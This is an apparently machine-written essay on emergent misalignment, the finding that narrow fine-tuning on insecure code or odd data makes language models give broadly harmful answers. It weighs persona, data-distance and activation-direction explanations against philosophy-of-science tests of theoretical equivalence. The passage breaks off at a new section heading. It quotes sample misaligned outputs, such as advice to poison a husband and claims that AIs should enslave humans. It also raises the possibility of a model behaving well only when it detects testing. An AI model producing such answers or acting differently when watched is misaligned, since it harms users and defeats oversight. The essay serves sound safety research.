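# How to tell whether rival explanations of an AI model's behaviour differ in more than words

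## What are the three explanations, and why suspect that they are one?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. Such models sometimes behave in ways their developers neither intended nor expected, and researchers explain this behaviour in three main vocabularies. The first describes the model as playing a character, or persona. The second refers to the training data and how closely a new question resembles it. The third refers to a pattern in the model's internal numbers that grows stronger when the behaviour appears.

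Researchers have used all three to explain emergent misalignment, the finding that a model given some extra training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. It is unclear whether the explanations compete. They may be one account in three vocabularies, in which case a dispute over which is right would be about words. If they make different predictions, an experiment could decide between them.

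The suspicion that the three explanations are one came up in the comments on J Bostock's half-joking post *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (2025), on the forum LessWrong. Bostock had given a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, extra training on 200 questions with harmless answers about excrement, such as "Dog poo" for what one might find on a pavement. Bostock then asked the model eight unrelated questions, 200 times each. Most answers were fine, but a few were not. In one, the model said it wanted to hack into government systems, and in another it encouraged the user to mix household cleaning products.

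One commenter explained this through personas. They argued that the model has read enough chatbot text to tell that these answers do not come from a normal assistant, and that the smallest change that fits them is a move towards the "evil version of ChatGPT" that people like to coax out. A second commenter first suggested that the new training had eroded the model's safety training, then revised this to say that the examples activate a "harmfulness" feature inside the model, which training reinforces. They thought the persona and feature explanations more or less agreed, and asked what the anthropomorphic wording added. The reply was that personas are a high-level description and safer to believe in than any particular mechanism, just as one can be sure that AlphaGo is good at Go without trusting any theory of how it picks its moves. The second commenter accepted this but still found the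 technical phrasing clearer. Another suggestion in the thread was that any "distributional shift" in the model's internals might make its safety mechanisms fail, and someone asked whether this and the eroded-safety idea were "the same, in different clothes".

The persona commenter also noticed that the two ideas started from opposite premises. In the eroded-safety idea, well-behaved assistants are rare in the text a model first learns from, and in the persona idea they are common. Yet both sounded like plausible explanations of emergent misalignment. So there are two worries about such explanations. Some may be the same claim in different words, and others may be different claims, each loose enough to fit whatever happened.

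### The basic concepts

Developers train a model in stages. In *pre-training*, it learns to continue passages from an enormous collection of books, web pages and code. Given "The capital of France is", for example, it learns to assign a high probability to "Paris". *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a few thousand exchanges between doctors and patients. The fine-tuning that turns a raw text predictor into a helpful chatbot is called *post-training*. A *prompt* is the text the model receives in use, and it changes the output without changing the model. For example, the same chatbot describes the weather differently when told to talk like a pirate. Here, the *starting model* means the model before the narrow fine-tuning under study. Some papers call this the "base model", but others reserve that term for a model that has had only pre-training.

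As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a *direction* is a way of moving from one point to another in that space. A toy model might have activations of only two numbers, where a larger first number makes the tone ruder, and some prompt might produce the activation (3, 1). *Steering* adds a chosen vector to the activation, so adding (2, 0) gives (5, 1) and a ruder answer. *Ablation* removes the part of the activation that lies along a direction, so ablating the direction of the first number leaves (0, 1). In general, for an activation *x* and a direction *v* of length one, steering replaces *x* with *x* + α*v*, where α sets the strength, and ablation replaces *x* with *x* − (*x*·*v*)*v*.

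Real activations have thousands of entries, and a meaningful direction rarely lines up with a single entry, so researchers have to search for these directions. A common tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Researchers call these directions features, or latents, and guess what each one stands for from the texts on which it is most active, so they would call one that responds mainly to recipes a cooking feature.

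### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported the original result in February 2025, and *Nature* published it in 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on requests for simple code. The training set had 6,000 examples, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). Evans explained in his talk *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that the user in these examples is fairly inexperienced, and the answer is code with a security flaw that nobody points out.

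After this training the model wrote insecure code, as expected. It also told a user who had had enough of her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze, and it said that AIs should enslave humans. According to Quanta Magazine, it gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger group. GPT-4o without the insecure-code training almost never did so. Selecting questions can exaggerate an effect, so the lower figure is the safer guide to how broad the misbehaviour was. Any explanation also has to account for the 80% of answers to the selected questions that were not clearly misaligned.

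The controls narrow the possible explanations somewhat. Fine-tuning on secure code produced no misalignment, and fine-tuning on insecure code produced almost none when the user had asked for it and given a reason. Evans also compared the insecure-code model with a jailbroken model, which had been fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. The insecure-code model still refused most such requests, which counts against the simplest version of the eroded-safety idea from the forum.

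Others have since reproduced the finding. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports higher misalignment in GPT-4o on all six of its tests, with the largest rise, 23.1 percentage points, on a test of deception. But the same paper cites a study that found no effect in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, after training on insecure code.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) mentions a pre-registered survey in which experts failed to predict the result. All the explanations below therefore came after the fact, so their fit with the original result is weak evidence for any of them.

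### The three explanations

*The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of the AI company Anthropic, gives the fullest statement of the **persona explanation**, though they do not claim the idea is original. They argue that a model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, because predicting what people write requires some model of those people. Post-training then selects and refines one character, "the Assistant". Each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is, and shifts weight towards characters who would have given that answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting model gives a malicious Assistant odds of 1 to 99 against an honest one, and that the malicious one is fifty times as likely to slip an undisclosed flaw into a user's code. A full update on one such example moves the odds to 50 to 99, a probability of about one in three,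 though actual training moves in much smaller steps. The misbehaviour spreads because the same malicious character, or a subversive or sarcastic one, would also give nasty answers about husbands and world government. The result is still a distribution over characters, so many answers can remain normal. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the persona accounts for everything a model does.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) aim to explain emergent misalignment without characters. They call it a "data-dependent generalization phenomenon" and say it can be predicted before the harmful training begins. They run the starting model on the training prompts and average the activations to get a central point for the training data. Then they run the same model on a new prompt and measure how far its activation lies from that point. The fine-tuned model's answer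 tends to be more "evil" when the prompt is closer to that point. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that evilness always falls as distance grows. On this **distribution-shift explanation**, the behaviour follows from what the training data were and how close the new prompt lies to them.

According to the **feature-direction explanation**, fine-tuning produces the misbehaviour by moving the model's activations along one direction or a few. In *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the pre-trained model underneath GPT-4o and looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on incorrect answers. The feature that stood out responded most, in pre-training texts, to quotations from morally questionable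 characters, such as a Nazi war criminal and a fictional villain. Steering along it could cause or suppress the misbehaviour. There are simpler ways to find a direction. According to Li and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues derived theirs from a difference between average activations in a misaligned model, and Chen and colleagues compared the activations that evil and kind instructions produce.

### Two meanings of "distribution shift"

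The phrase "distribution shift" causes confusion in these discussions because it has two meanings. In machine learning it usually means that the prompts a model gets in use differ from those in its training data, as when a model trained on requests for Python code gets a question about marriage. People also use it for a change in the model itself, when fine-tuning alters the distribution of its outputs or activations. In the forum comment about a shift "in the model's activations", it has this second meaning. A model that used to give harmless answers and now gives some harmful ones has shifted in the second sense by definition, so calling the change a distribution shift doesn't explain it. Below, the phrase always has the first meaning, a difference between the fine-tuning data and the prompt at hand.

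Neither sense covers how surprising the training answers are to the starting model. In Bostock's experiment, the excrement data began at a loss of about 6 nats, and ordinary answers to the same questions at about 3. A nat is a unit of surprise, and 6 nats correspond to a probability of roughly 1 in 400 for the next piece of text, and 3 nats to roughly 1 in 20. The excrement data could have done more harm only because they pushed the model harder, but another participant's result suggests that the content of the data matters too. That participant tried a version of the data in the language of mystical non-dualism ("The litter box and the one who provides it are undivided awareness"), which began at about 7 nats and caused less misalignment. These were quick experiments on a small model.

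### Where the explanations run together

Defenders of each explanation borrow from the others. OpenAI calls its direction a "misaligned persona" feature, and advises anyone predicting how a model will generalise to ask what sort of person would excel at the training task, which is almost word for word the persona explanation. Marks and colleagues cite OpenAI's direction as evidence for their own explanation. Evans, in his talk, combined personas with closeness to the data. He argued that a malicious assistant is more likely to write bad code, so training on bad code makes the assistant more malicious, and nothing in the data counteracts this. He added that the effect is strongest when the prompt resembles the training data.

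Li and colleagues set out to rebut the other two explanations, but they too measure distances in activation space. When they made small changes to the wording of prompts, distance no longer predicted the answers reliably, so they turned to a direction, which they fitted separately for each model and training set. They would reply that they dispute a *general* direction, one that is the same whatever the training data, and a *general* evil persona. Those claims could be false while theirs is true. If they are right about that, at least some versions of the three explanations differ in substance, and the shared vocabulary hides the difference.

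### What hangs on the answer

A developer with a misbehaving model has to decide what to change, and each explanation suggests a different change. On the persona explanation, the developer should change what the data imply about the character. Marks and colleagues favour *inoculation prompts*, training-time instructions that ask for the bad behaviour, so that insecure code becomes a sign of obedience rather than malice. They compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. They would also add stories about AI systems that behave admirably. On the distribution-shift explanation, the developer should look at the choice of training data, including their format. When Li and colleagues changed the format of their training sets but kept the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. On the feature-direction explanation, the developer can leave the data alone and edit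 the activations. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that steering a single "assistant persona" feature brought misalignment scores below 1% in every misaligned model the researchers tried.

A remedy's success does not show that the explanation behind it is correct. OpenAI took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. Just 120 examples were enough to reduce measured misalignment to 0%. The secure code may have worked because it gave fresh evidence of an honest character, because it was better data, or, as OpenAI explains it, because it suppressed the misaligned feature.

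The differences start to matter when a remedy works only in part, because the explanation a developer believes also determines where they look for remaining misbehaviour. Ordinary questions are a fair test if the remedy has restored a well-meaning character across the board, but they are the least likely to reveal misbehaviour that depends on how closely a prompt resembles the training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures containing varying amounts of insecure code. They found that a coding context around a question, such as a code template or a note about a Python programmer, brought out misalignment that the plain question could fail to reveal. A developer who tested only plain questions could have released such a model believing it was repaired.

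## When are two theories the same theory in different words?

To judge whether the persona, distribution-shift and feature-direction explanations are one explanation, it helps to know what makes any two theories the same. Philosophers of science have studied this question mostly through examples from physics. The 1729 English translation of Newton's *Principia* is an easy case, because it clearly states the same theory of gravity as the Latin original of 1687. The version of mechanics that Joseph-Louis Lagrange presented in 1788 is harder to classify. Instead of adding up the forces on a body, as Newton did, it derives the motion from a function related to the energy of the whole system. In standard cases the two methods give the same predictions. Weatherall (2018), in *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics*, asks whether Lagrange had a new theory or a more convenient way of writing Newton's.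 He thinks the answer depends on what one takes the content of a physical theory to be, and philosophers have proposed several ways to make that precise.

### Agreement on every prediction

Two theories are *empirically equivalent* if they predict the same observations in every possible case. They are *theoretically equivalent* if they give the same account of the world, and so are one theory stated twice. Newton's theory of gravity and Einstein's general relativity are neither. Their predictions for the Earth's orbit are very close, but their predictions for Mercury's differ by an amount that astronomers can measure. Philosophers usually accept that theories with different predictions cannot be the same theory. They disagree more about whether theories with the same predictions must be. Weatherall lists several philosophers, mostly from the first two thirds of the twentieth century, who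 thought so. If a theory is only a tool for making predictions, or if only testable statements mean anything, then two theories that make all the same predictions can differ only in wording.

Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980) gives an example of theories that differ only in how fast they say the whole universe is moving. The example is central to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. Suppose one Newtonian holds that the universe as a whole is at rest in absolute space, and another holds that it drifts at a constant velocity *u*. If the first puts a planet at position *x*(*t*), the second puts it at *x*(*t*) + *ut*. The distance between any two bodies is the same for both, because *ut* cancels when one position is subtracted from the other. Accelerations are also the same, because a constant velocity adds nothing to them. Newton's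 law of gravity depends only on masses and distances, so *F* = *ma* holds equally well on both accounts, and no measurement made inside the universe can favour either. Each value of *u* gives another such theory, so there are infinitely many.

Two physicists who accept Newton's mechanics but disagree about absolute velocity make the same predictions. Newton believed in absolute rest, so in his view they disagree about a fact, though one that nobody could discover. *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?* (Norton, 2003) reports an overwhelming modern consensus that they hold the same theory. Absolute velocity isn't needed to derive any prediction, so physicists today drop it, and the two physicists' claims about it add nothing to the theory they share. It remains open whether "absolute velocity" refers to anything, and no prediction bears on that question.

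Even empirical equivalence can be difficult to establish. In Bohmian mechanics, a version of quantum theory, particles always have definite positions, while in the standard version they generally do not. Weatherall explains that to show the two versions make the same predictions, one must show that every measurement can be understood as a measurement of position, and that this argument relies on assumptions about which measuring devices are possible. Norton adds that the agreement is not quite exact. David Bohm noted an extremely small chance of an observable difference, and compared it to the chance that a kettle placed on a fire will freeze.

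Two theories can easily both fit the observations made so far. Worrall (2009), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, calls this data equivalence. He argues that one can always construct a data-equivalent rival to a theory, but that this is no threat because the rival need not be as well supported. All three explanations of emergent misalignment fit the original finding about insecure code, but data equivalence on one result is very weak evidence that they are the same theory.

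### Translating one theory into another

If agreement on predictions is not enough, the natural further requirement is that each theory can be translated into the other. W. V. O. Quine gave the example of a physics in which the words "electron" and "molecule" are swapped throughout. Its textbooks would say that a water electron contains two hydrogen atoms, but a reader who knew about the swap would learn the same physics. Quine (1975), in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, proposed a general test based on such cases. Two formulations express the same theory if they are empirically equivalent and replacing each predicate in one with some expression in the other's vocabulary can make it logically equivalent to the other. (A predicate is an expression that is true or false of things, such as "is an electron".) Quine called this replacement a *reconstrual*.

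The test counts some different theories as the same, as Barrett and Halvorson show in *Glymour and Quine on Theoretical Equivalence* with two very small theories. Let *P* and *Q* be two unobservable properties, so that the theories can't differ in their predictions. The short theory is "There is exactly one thing, and it is *P*". The long theory is "There is exactly one thing, and it is *P* and *Q*". Reading *P* in the short theory as "*P* and *Q*" turns it into the long theory, so the two pass the test. Yet only the short theory leaves open whether the thing is *Q*. Barrett and Halvorson also found pairs that pass when translated in one direction and fail in the other, although sameness should hold in both directions.

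Quine's own use of the test was not always reliable either. He thought it would show that two cosmologies were the same theory, one with infinite space and the other with finite space in which objects shrink as they move away from the centre. Magnus (2003), in *Underdetermination and the Problem of Identical Rivals*, objects that the finite cosmology's predicate "is the centre of the universe" is true of exactly one point, and that the infinite cosmology has no special point with which to translate it.

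Clark Glymour had already proposed a stricter requirement in 1970, in *Theoretical Realism and Theoretical Equivalence*. Two theories are *definitionally equivalent* if each can define all of the other's vocabulary, and if, once both have added those definitions, exactly the same statements follow from them. Take two toy theories about parts and wholes. One uses the word "part" in the sense in which everything is a part of itself. It has three axioms:

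- Everything is a part of itself.
- If *x* is a part of *y* and *y* is a part of *z*, then *x* is a part of *z*.
- Two different things are never parts of each other.

The other theory uses "proper part", which excludes the thing itself, and has two axioms:

- Nothing is a proper part of itself.
- If *x* is a proper part of *y* and *y* is a proper part of *z*, then *x* is a proper part of *z*.

Each theory's term can be defined using the other's. "*x* is a proper part of *y*" means "*x* is a part of *y*, and *x* is not *y*", and "*x* is a part of *y*" means "*x* is a proper part of *y*, or *x* is *y*". With these definitions, the axioms of each theory follow from those of the other. For instance, one axiom of the part theory is that two different things are never parts of each other. If *x* and *y* were different and each were a part of the other, each would be a proper part of the other.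 Then *x* would be a proper part of itself, which the proper-part theory rules out. The theories would seem contradictory to someone who took "part" and "proper part" for the same word, because everything is a part of itself in one theory and nothing is a proper part of itself in the other.

Translating a statement into the other language and back also preserves its meaning. Translating "*x* is a proper part of *y*" into the language of parts and back gives "*x* is a proper part of *y* or *x* is *y*, and *x* is not *y*", which means the same as the original. The short and long theories about *P* and *Q* fail this test. In the long theory *Q* is true of everything, so any translation back has to turn it into something that is true of everything, and the question that the short theory left open is lost.

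Formal translation is still not enough, because it doesn't take into account what the words mean. Weatherall reports an example that grew out of Lawrence Sklar's criticism of Glymour. The same mathematics describes the random motion of a pollen grain in water and the random movement of a share price. Replacing "position" with "price" throughout turns the first theory into the second, even though they are about different things. In a shorter example from Barrett and Halvorson, "There is exactly one thing, and it is *P*" and "There is exactly one thing, and it is not *P*" translate perfectly into each other and back if one swaps *P* with "not *P*", but they contradict each other if *P* means the same in both.

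For this reason some philosophers think that no formal test can settle the matter. Sebastian De Haro argues in *Theoretical Equivalence and Duality* (2019) that a criterion of equivalence needs an account of how to interpret the theories. James Nguyen, whose view Weatherall summarises, would count two theories as equivalent when they permit the same claims and inferences in the same circumstances. This criterion does not require a formal language. Weatherall replies that interpretations can also be worded differently, so one would still have to decide when two of them are the same.

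### When one situation has many descriptions

Glymour's requirement can also be too strict. He applied it to two versions of Newtonian gravity. In the usual version, a gravitational field makes bodies accelerate. In the geometrised version, bodies follow the straightest paths through a curved spacetime, and there is no gravitational field. A theorem by Andrzej Trautman shows how to translate either version into the other while keeping all the masses and trajectories the same. But several different fields correspond to the same curved spacetime, so the translation back to the usual version is not unique, and Glymour concluded that these were two theories.

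Weatherall noticed that the same reasoning would count two versions of electromagnetism as different theories. Physicists write electromagnetism either with fields or with quantities called potentials, and many different potentials give the same field. Yet they move freely between the two versions, because they regard those potentials as descriptions of the same situation. Maps of a hilly region are a simpler example. One kind gives the height of each place above some chosen zero, and another gives only the differences in height between places. Adding five metres to every height changes the first kind of map but not the second. The height maps carry extra information only if their zero stands for something real, such as sea level.

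*Categorical equivalence*, which Hans Halvorson and Weatherall proposed, builds this choice into the test. It represents each theory by its models, which are the complete situations the theory allows, and by arrows that link models when one can be turned into the other without losing any structure. Two theories are equivalent if a mapping from the first theory's models and arrows to the second's preserves predictions and meets three conditions. The mapping must reach every model of the second theory, or a harmless relabelling of it. Every arrow between two models it reaches must come from an arrow between the models that map to them. Different arrows between the same two models must stay different.

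If one draws an arrow between any two height maps that differ only in their zero, all three conditions hold and the two kinds of map are equivalent. Without those arrows, the condition about where arrows come from fails. Two height maps whose zeros are five metres apart both go to the same difference map, which has an arrow to itself, but no arrow joins the two height maps. Likewise, the two versions of Newtonian gravity are equivalent if one counts the several fields as one situation, and otherwise Glymour's verdict stands. Researchers who study neural networks face a similar choice, because they can often rotate the coordinates of a network's activations and adjust the next layer to compensate without changing any output.

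So the formal test gives an answer only after someone has decided which differences are real. *Respecting Boundaries* (2023) credits Thomas Barrett with the general point that choosing a way to identify a theory's content also commits you to a standard of equivalence. Another worry is that categorical equivalence is too weak. Weatherall discusses a made-up collection of featureless points, with arrows chosen to match those of some physical theory. This collection might pass the test even though it hardly counts as a theory of anything. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a real problem.

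### What a translation has to preserve

Logicians have a related dispute about when two logics are *notational variants*, meaning that they have the same content in different symbols. According to Kocurek's *On the Concept of a Notational Variant*, several logicians, including Rohan French, have held that it is enough for each logic to be translatable into the other in a way that meets two conditions. The translations must preserve which conclusions follow from which premises, and translating any formula into the other logic and back must give a formula equivalent to the original.

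Kocurek proves that even propositional logic and first-order logic meet this standard, though no logician regards them as the same logic in two notations. Propositional logic deals only with whole sentences, joined by words such as "and" and "not". First-order logic also has "all" and "some", and can express what the parts of a sentence are about. The proof groups equivalent formulas within each logic, then orders the groups by what follows from what. Both logics give the same abstract structure, so some matching between them must exist. But the matching ignores how formulas are built, and no computer program could carry it out in general. Kocurek therefore adds that a translation should be *schematic*, meaning that it should build the translation of a complex formula from the translations of its parts, following a fixed pattern. He shows that no schematic translation takes first-order logic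 into propositional logic.

In linguistics, Kent Johnson has compared the notational variants of a grammar to scales of measurement. If yesterday was 10 °C (50 °F) and today is 20 °C (68 °F), the ratio of today's temperature to yesterday's is 2 in Celsius and 1.36 in Fahrenheit, so the ratio depends on the scale. Ratios between differences are the same on both scales. A rise from 20 °C to 40 °C is twice a rise from 10 °C to 20 °C, and in Fahrenheit the rises are 36 and 18 degrees. Johnson suggests that linguists can compare equally good grammars in the same way, and treat as real whatever stays the same across all of them. This makes notational variants useful, although linguists first have to know which grammars are equally good.

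### If two different theories fit all the evidence

Suppose two theories are empirically equivalent but really are different. The *underdetermination* argument relies on this possibility. Its premises are that every theory has a rival that makes the same predictions, and that evidence supports a theory only through its predictions. If both are true, evidence supports the two rivals equally, and no amount of it can justify believing one rather than the other.

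Defenders of underdetermination, the claim that evidence cannot settle which theory is true, sometimes compare theories to curves. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points on a graph, and each new point rules out infinitely many of them but leaves infinitely many others. If explanations of a model's behaviour were like that, a dispute between an explanation based on personas and one based on directions could be real even though no experiment could settle it. Norton points out that writers in science studies also use the argument to show that social or political factors must fill the gap that evidence leaves.

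Pierre Duhem, a French physicist who wrote on the philosophy of science early in the twentieth century, described a related difficulty with individual experiments. A hypothesis makes observable predictions only when combined with *auxiliary assumptions*, for example about the instruments or other forces at work. Duhem's example was Léon Foucault's test of two theories of light. The particle theory predicted that light would travel faster in water than in air, and the wave theory predicted the opposite. Foucault found that light travels faster in air. But the particle theory's prediction also depended on assumptions about how water acts on the particles, and Duhem argued that physicists could have kept the theory by changing those assumptions if they had thought it worth the trouble. He also pointed out that refuting the particle theory would not prove the wave theory, because light might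 be something else.

Scientists do keep theories in this way, and it can be the right thing to do. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also differed from the prediction, they proposed another planet, Vulcan. But Vulcan didn't exist, and general relativity later explained the discrepancy.

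A failed prediction can carry information about the individual assumptions behind it. Norton cites a result by Wesley Salmon that a failure can refute a hypothesis and an auxiliary assumption jointly while raising the probability of each. Suppose a staircase lamp has a switch at the top and another at the bottom, and is on when both are up or both are down. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that both are up and a 30% chance of each of the other three arrangements, so each switch has a 40% chance of being up. The hypothesis that the top switch is up, together with the assumption that the bottom one is up, predicts that the lamp is on. If the lamp is off, the two can't both be true, but exactly one switch must be up, so the chance for each rises to 50%. How a failure affects the probability of each assumption depends on what else one knows, and one can often work it out.

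### Does every theory have such a rival?

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin attacked the underdetermination argument in *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they first use Duhem's point against it. A theory's predictions depend on auxiliary assumptions, which change as knowledge grows. New instruments also change what counts as observable. Two theories that agree on every prediction today may therefore disagree later, so any judgement that they are empirically equivalent holds only for a particular state of science. Norton gives a historical example. Physicists eventually found observable differences between a theory that describes heat without mentioning molecules and one that explains it by their motion, though the search might once have seemed hopeless. They found these differences by looking beyond everyday examples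 of heating.

If auxiliary assumptions are the problem, one reply is to include them in the theories and compare whole systems of belief. Another is to accept that any particular rival may not last, but argue that there will always be some rival. That would be enough to cause trouble whenever anyone had to decide what to believe, but this claim is much harder to show than the one about Newton and absolute velocity.

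Laudan and Leplin's other objection is that evidence can support a theory without following from it, and that some of a theory's consequences don't support it. Seeing a black crow gives some support to the claim that the next crow will be black, although neither statement follows from the other. The hypothesis that reading scripture brings on puberty in boys predicts that boys who read scripture will reach puberty. They do, but this doesn't support the hypothesis, because other boys do too. Two theories with the same consequences can therefore differ in support, for example because one of them follows from a more general theory that has independent evidence.

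This objection has a limit, which is easiest to see with probabilities. For two hypotheses *H*₁ and *H*₂ and some evidence *E*, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(*H*₁ | *E*) / *P*(*H*₂ | *E*) = [*P*(*E* | *H*₁) / *P*(*E* | *H*₂)] × [*P*(*H*₁) / *P*(*H*₂)].

If each possible observation has the same probability under both hypotheses, the fraction in the first pair of brackets is always 1 and the odds never change, as Norton acknowledges. On a Bayesian view, the kind of advantage that Laudan and Leplin describe has to be in the starting odds, which people can disagree about.

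André Kukla answered Laudan and Leplin with methods for producing a rival to any theory *T*. One rival says that everything observable happens just as *T* predicts, but *T* is false. Another says that the world obeys *T* whenever someone is observing it and behaves differently the rest of the time. The philosopher Kyle Stanford, in his encyclopedia entry, thinks that such rivals are only versions of Descartes' deceiving demon. They threaten every belief equally, including the belief that there are trees, so they create no special problem for science. Norton also objects that the evidence supports these rivals less well than it supports *T*. Someone who believes that God made the world in 4004 BC, complete with fossils, needs the whole of ordinary geology to work out which fossils to expect, but denies that the history it describes ever happened. The fossils are good evidence for that history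 and give no support to the belief that the world was created in 4004 BC.

Developers of language models have to take seriously the possibility that a model behaves well only when it can tell that someone is testing it. This possibility resembles Kukla's recipe about observation, but such a model is not empirically equivalent to a reliably well-behaved one, because a developer can disguise the tests or look at records of ordinary use.

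### Are the convincing examples one theory after all?

Norton also questions the examples that philosophers use to make underdetermination plausible. Suppose someone proves, in an argument short enough for a journal article, that two theories have the same observable consequences. Each theory has too many consequences to list, so the proof will almost certainly have to describe them using that theory's own central concepts. For the proof to work, the two sets of concepts must therefore match closely. If they match completely, the theories are probably one theory in two formulations. If one theory has something left over, that part is not needed for any prediction and is probably not real.

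Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the ether illustrates the second possibility. With suitable adjustments, it predicts the same slowed clocks and shortened rods as Einstein's special relativity, but it also includes a state of absolute rest that no observation could identify. Most physicists dropped the state of rest and were left with Einstein's theory. Lorentz continued to believe in absolute rest, and Norton admits that nothing forced him to stop. Norton's argument shows only that such pairs of theories are strong candidates for being one theory. That is enough for his purpose, because doubtful examples cannot support the general claim that every theory has a real rival.

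Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010), in *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination*, call this "the identical rivals response" and note that it is hard to reconcile with Laudan and Leplin's response. On an argument adapted from Norton, it is always reasonable, at least at first, to suspect that empirically equivalent theories are the same theory. On an argument from Laudan and Leplin, it is never appropriate, presumably because later discoveries might still separate the two. Each argument seems right about some cases. Nobody expects an instrument that detects absolute velocity, but scientists have also declared theories identical too soon.

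Magnus gives an example from quantum mechanics, which had two versions in 1926, Werner Heisenberg's matrix mechanics and Erwin Schrödinger's wave mechanics. Schrödinger and Carl Eckart each published an argument that the two were equivalent, and physicists and philosophers have repeated this ever since. The historian F. A. Muller listed almost fifty sources that do, but he also showed that the two versions differed at the time over something an experiment might have tested. In Schrödinger's version, an electron was a wave of mass and charge spread out in space, so a detector that covered only part of the wave should register only part of the electron's charge. This prediction did not follow from matrix mechanics, which had no straightforward way to represent positions in space. The difference went away when physicists later added the idea that the wave collapses to one place when someone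 observes it. The two became one theory partly because physicists who already thought them equivalent developed them that way.

Stanford worries less about exact equivalents than about theories nobody has thought of yet, which would fit the present evidence as well as the favoured theory but differ from it in some future test. He points out that the evidence that once supported Aristotle's mechanics also fitted Descartes', and the evidence for Descartes' also fitted Newton's, though in each case nobody had yet thought of the later theory. If this has happened repeatedly, such theories probably exist now too. His critics question how far one can generalise from these episodes, and many philosophers agree with Philip Kitcher, who wants to see a rival before he gives up any confidence in a theory.

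Stanford's worry applies more strongly to emergent misalignment than to mature physics. Research on emergent misalignment is young, and commenters on Bostock's post had already suggested a fourth explanation, eroded safety training. An experiment that refuted two of the original three explanations would therefore not establish the third.

### Explanations without a formal language

Definitional and categorical equivalence cannot be applied directly to explanations such as "the model has taken on a malicious persona", because there is no agreed vocabulary to translate and there are no axioms to check. One could formalise the explanations first. The persona explanation might become a rule for updating probabilities over a fixed list of characters, and the distribution-shift explanation might become a formula that converts a distance into an expected rate of misbehaviour. But a proof about these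 formal versions would hold only for them, so someone with a looser idea of a persona could accept the proof and deny that it applied to their explanation.

Norton's presumption of sameness doesn't apply to these explanations either, because it covers only theories that someone has proved empirically equivalent, and nobody has proved that here. People only have an impression that the explanations are much the same. The physicists who claimed equivalence in 1926 had considerably stronger grounds, and their claim was still premature.

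The idea behind the round trip still works in an informal version, which is close to Nguyen's criterion. Suppose one person says that Tom is grumpy because he is tired, and another says it is because he slept for four hours. If "tired" just means "has slept too little", these are the same explanation. But if "tired" also covers a man who slept well and is worn out after a day of digging, translating it as "has slept too little" leaves him out. The two explanations then agree about Tom but allow different inferences about the man who has been digging. We can likewise ask whether either of two explanations of a model's behaviour permits an inference about some new case that the other does not.

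Kocurek's requirement that a translation follow a fixed pattern is also useful here. The translation between two explanations' vocabularies should be settled before the results come in, and should apply to new models and new training data without revision. Otherwise, a researcher could always make the explanations agree by deciding, after seeing each result, which persona a given direction stands for, and nobody could use that translation to predict anything.

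Duhem's point carries over best of all, and it is a bigger problem here than in physics because loose explanations leave most of their auxiliary assumptions unstated. For example, Qwen3-32B reportedly showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code, and supporters of three different explanations can all accept this result without giving up their view. Those who favour personas can say that the model did not recognise the code as malicious. Those who favour distribution shift can say that the test questions were too far from the training data, and those who favour directions can say that training moved the activations along some other direction. Auxiliary assumptions can also make different explanations agree. Owain Evans has suggested that a malicious character is more likely to appear when the prompt resembles the training data. With that assumption added, the persona explanation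 also predicts that misbehaviour fades as prompts become less like the training data.

Whether two such explanations make the same predictions therefore depends on the assumptions that accompany each one, so those assumptions have to be stated first. It may then be possible to test them separately, as with Neptune and Vulcan. Astronomers proposed each planet to save a theory, and they could look for each one separately. Similarly, a researcher who says that Qwen3-32B did not recognise the code as malicious can show the model the code and ask what is wrong with the code. A wrong answer would give the researcher's assumption some support, and a right one would count against it.

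Magnus thinks one can make progress without a general criterion of sameness. When a scientist takes two formulations to be different, one can treat them as rivals and ask whether evidence could decide between them. They are different if it could. Otherwise, one can ask whether anything important depends on the choice, and if nothing does, it hardly matters whether they are one theory or two. David Chalmers has a complementary test for disputes about words, which is to ban the disputed term and see whether any disagreement is left. The choice between explanations of emergent misalignment does matter, because they imply different repairs. Machine-learning training methods are easier to compare than explanations of behaviour because they come with equations, so one can prove or refute a claim that two of them are the same.

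## When have two machine-learning methods proved to be one, and when have they come apart?

Machine-learning researchers have shown several times that two methods with different histories and vocabularies do the same calculation. Each result holds only under certain conditions, and people have since used the methods where those conditions fail. Three of the four cases below concern ways of training a model. The fourth concerns what a trained language model is doing when it learns from examples in its prompt, so it is closer to the dispute over emergent misalignment.

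### Counting words or predicting them

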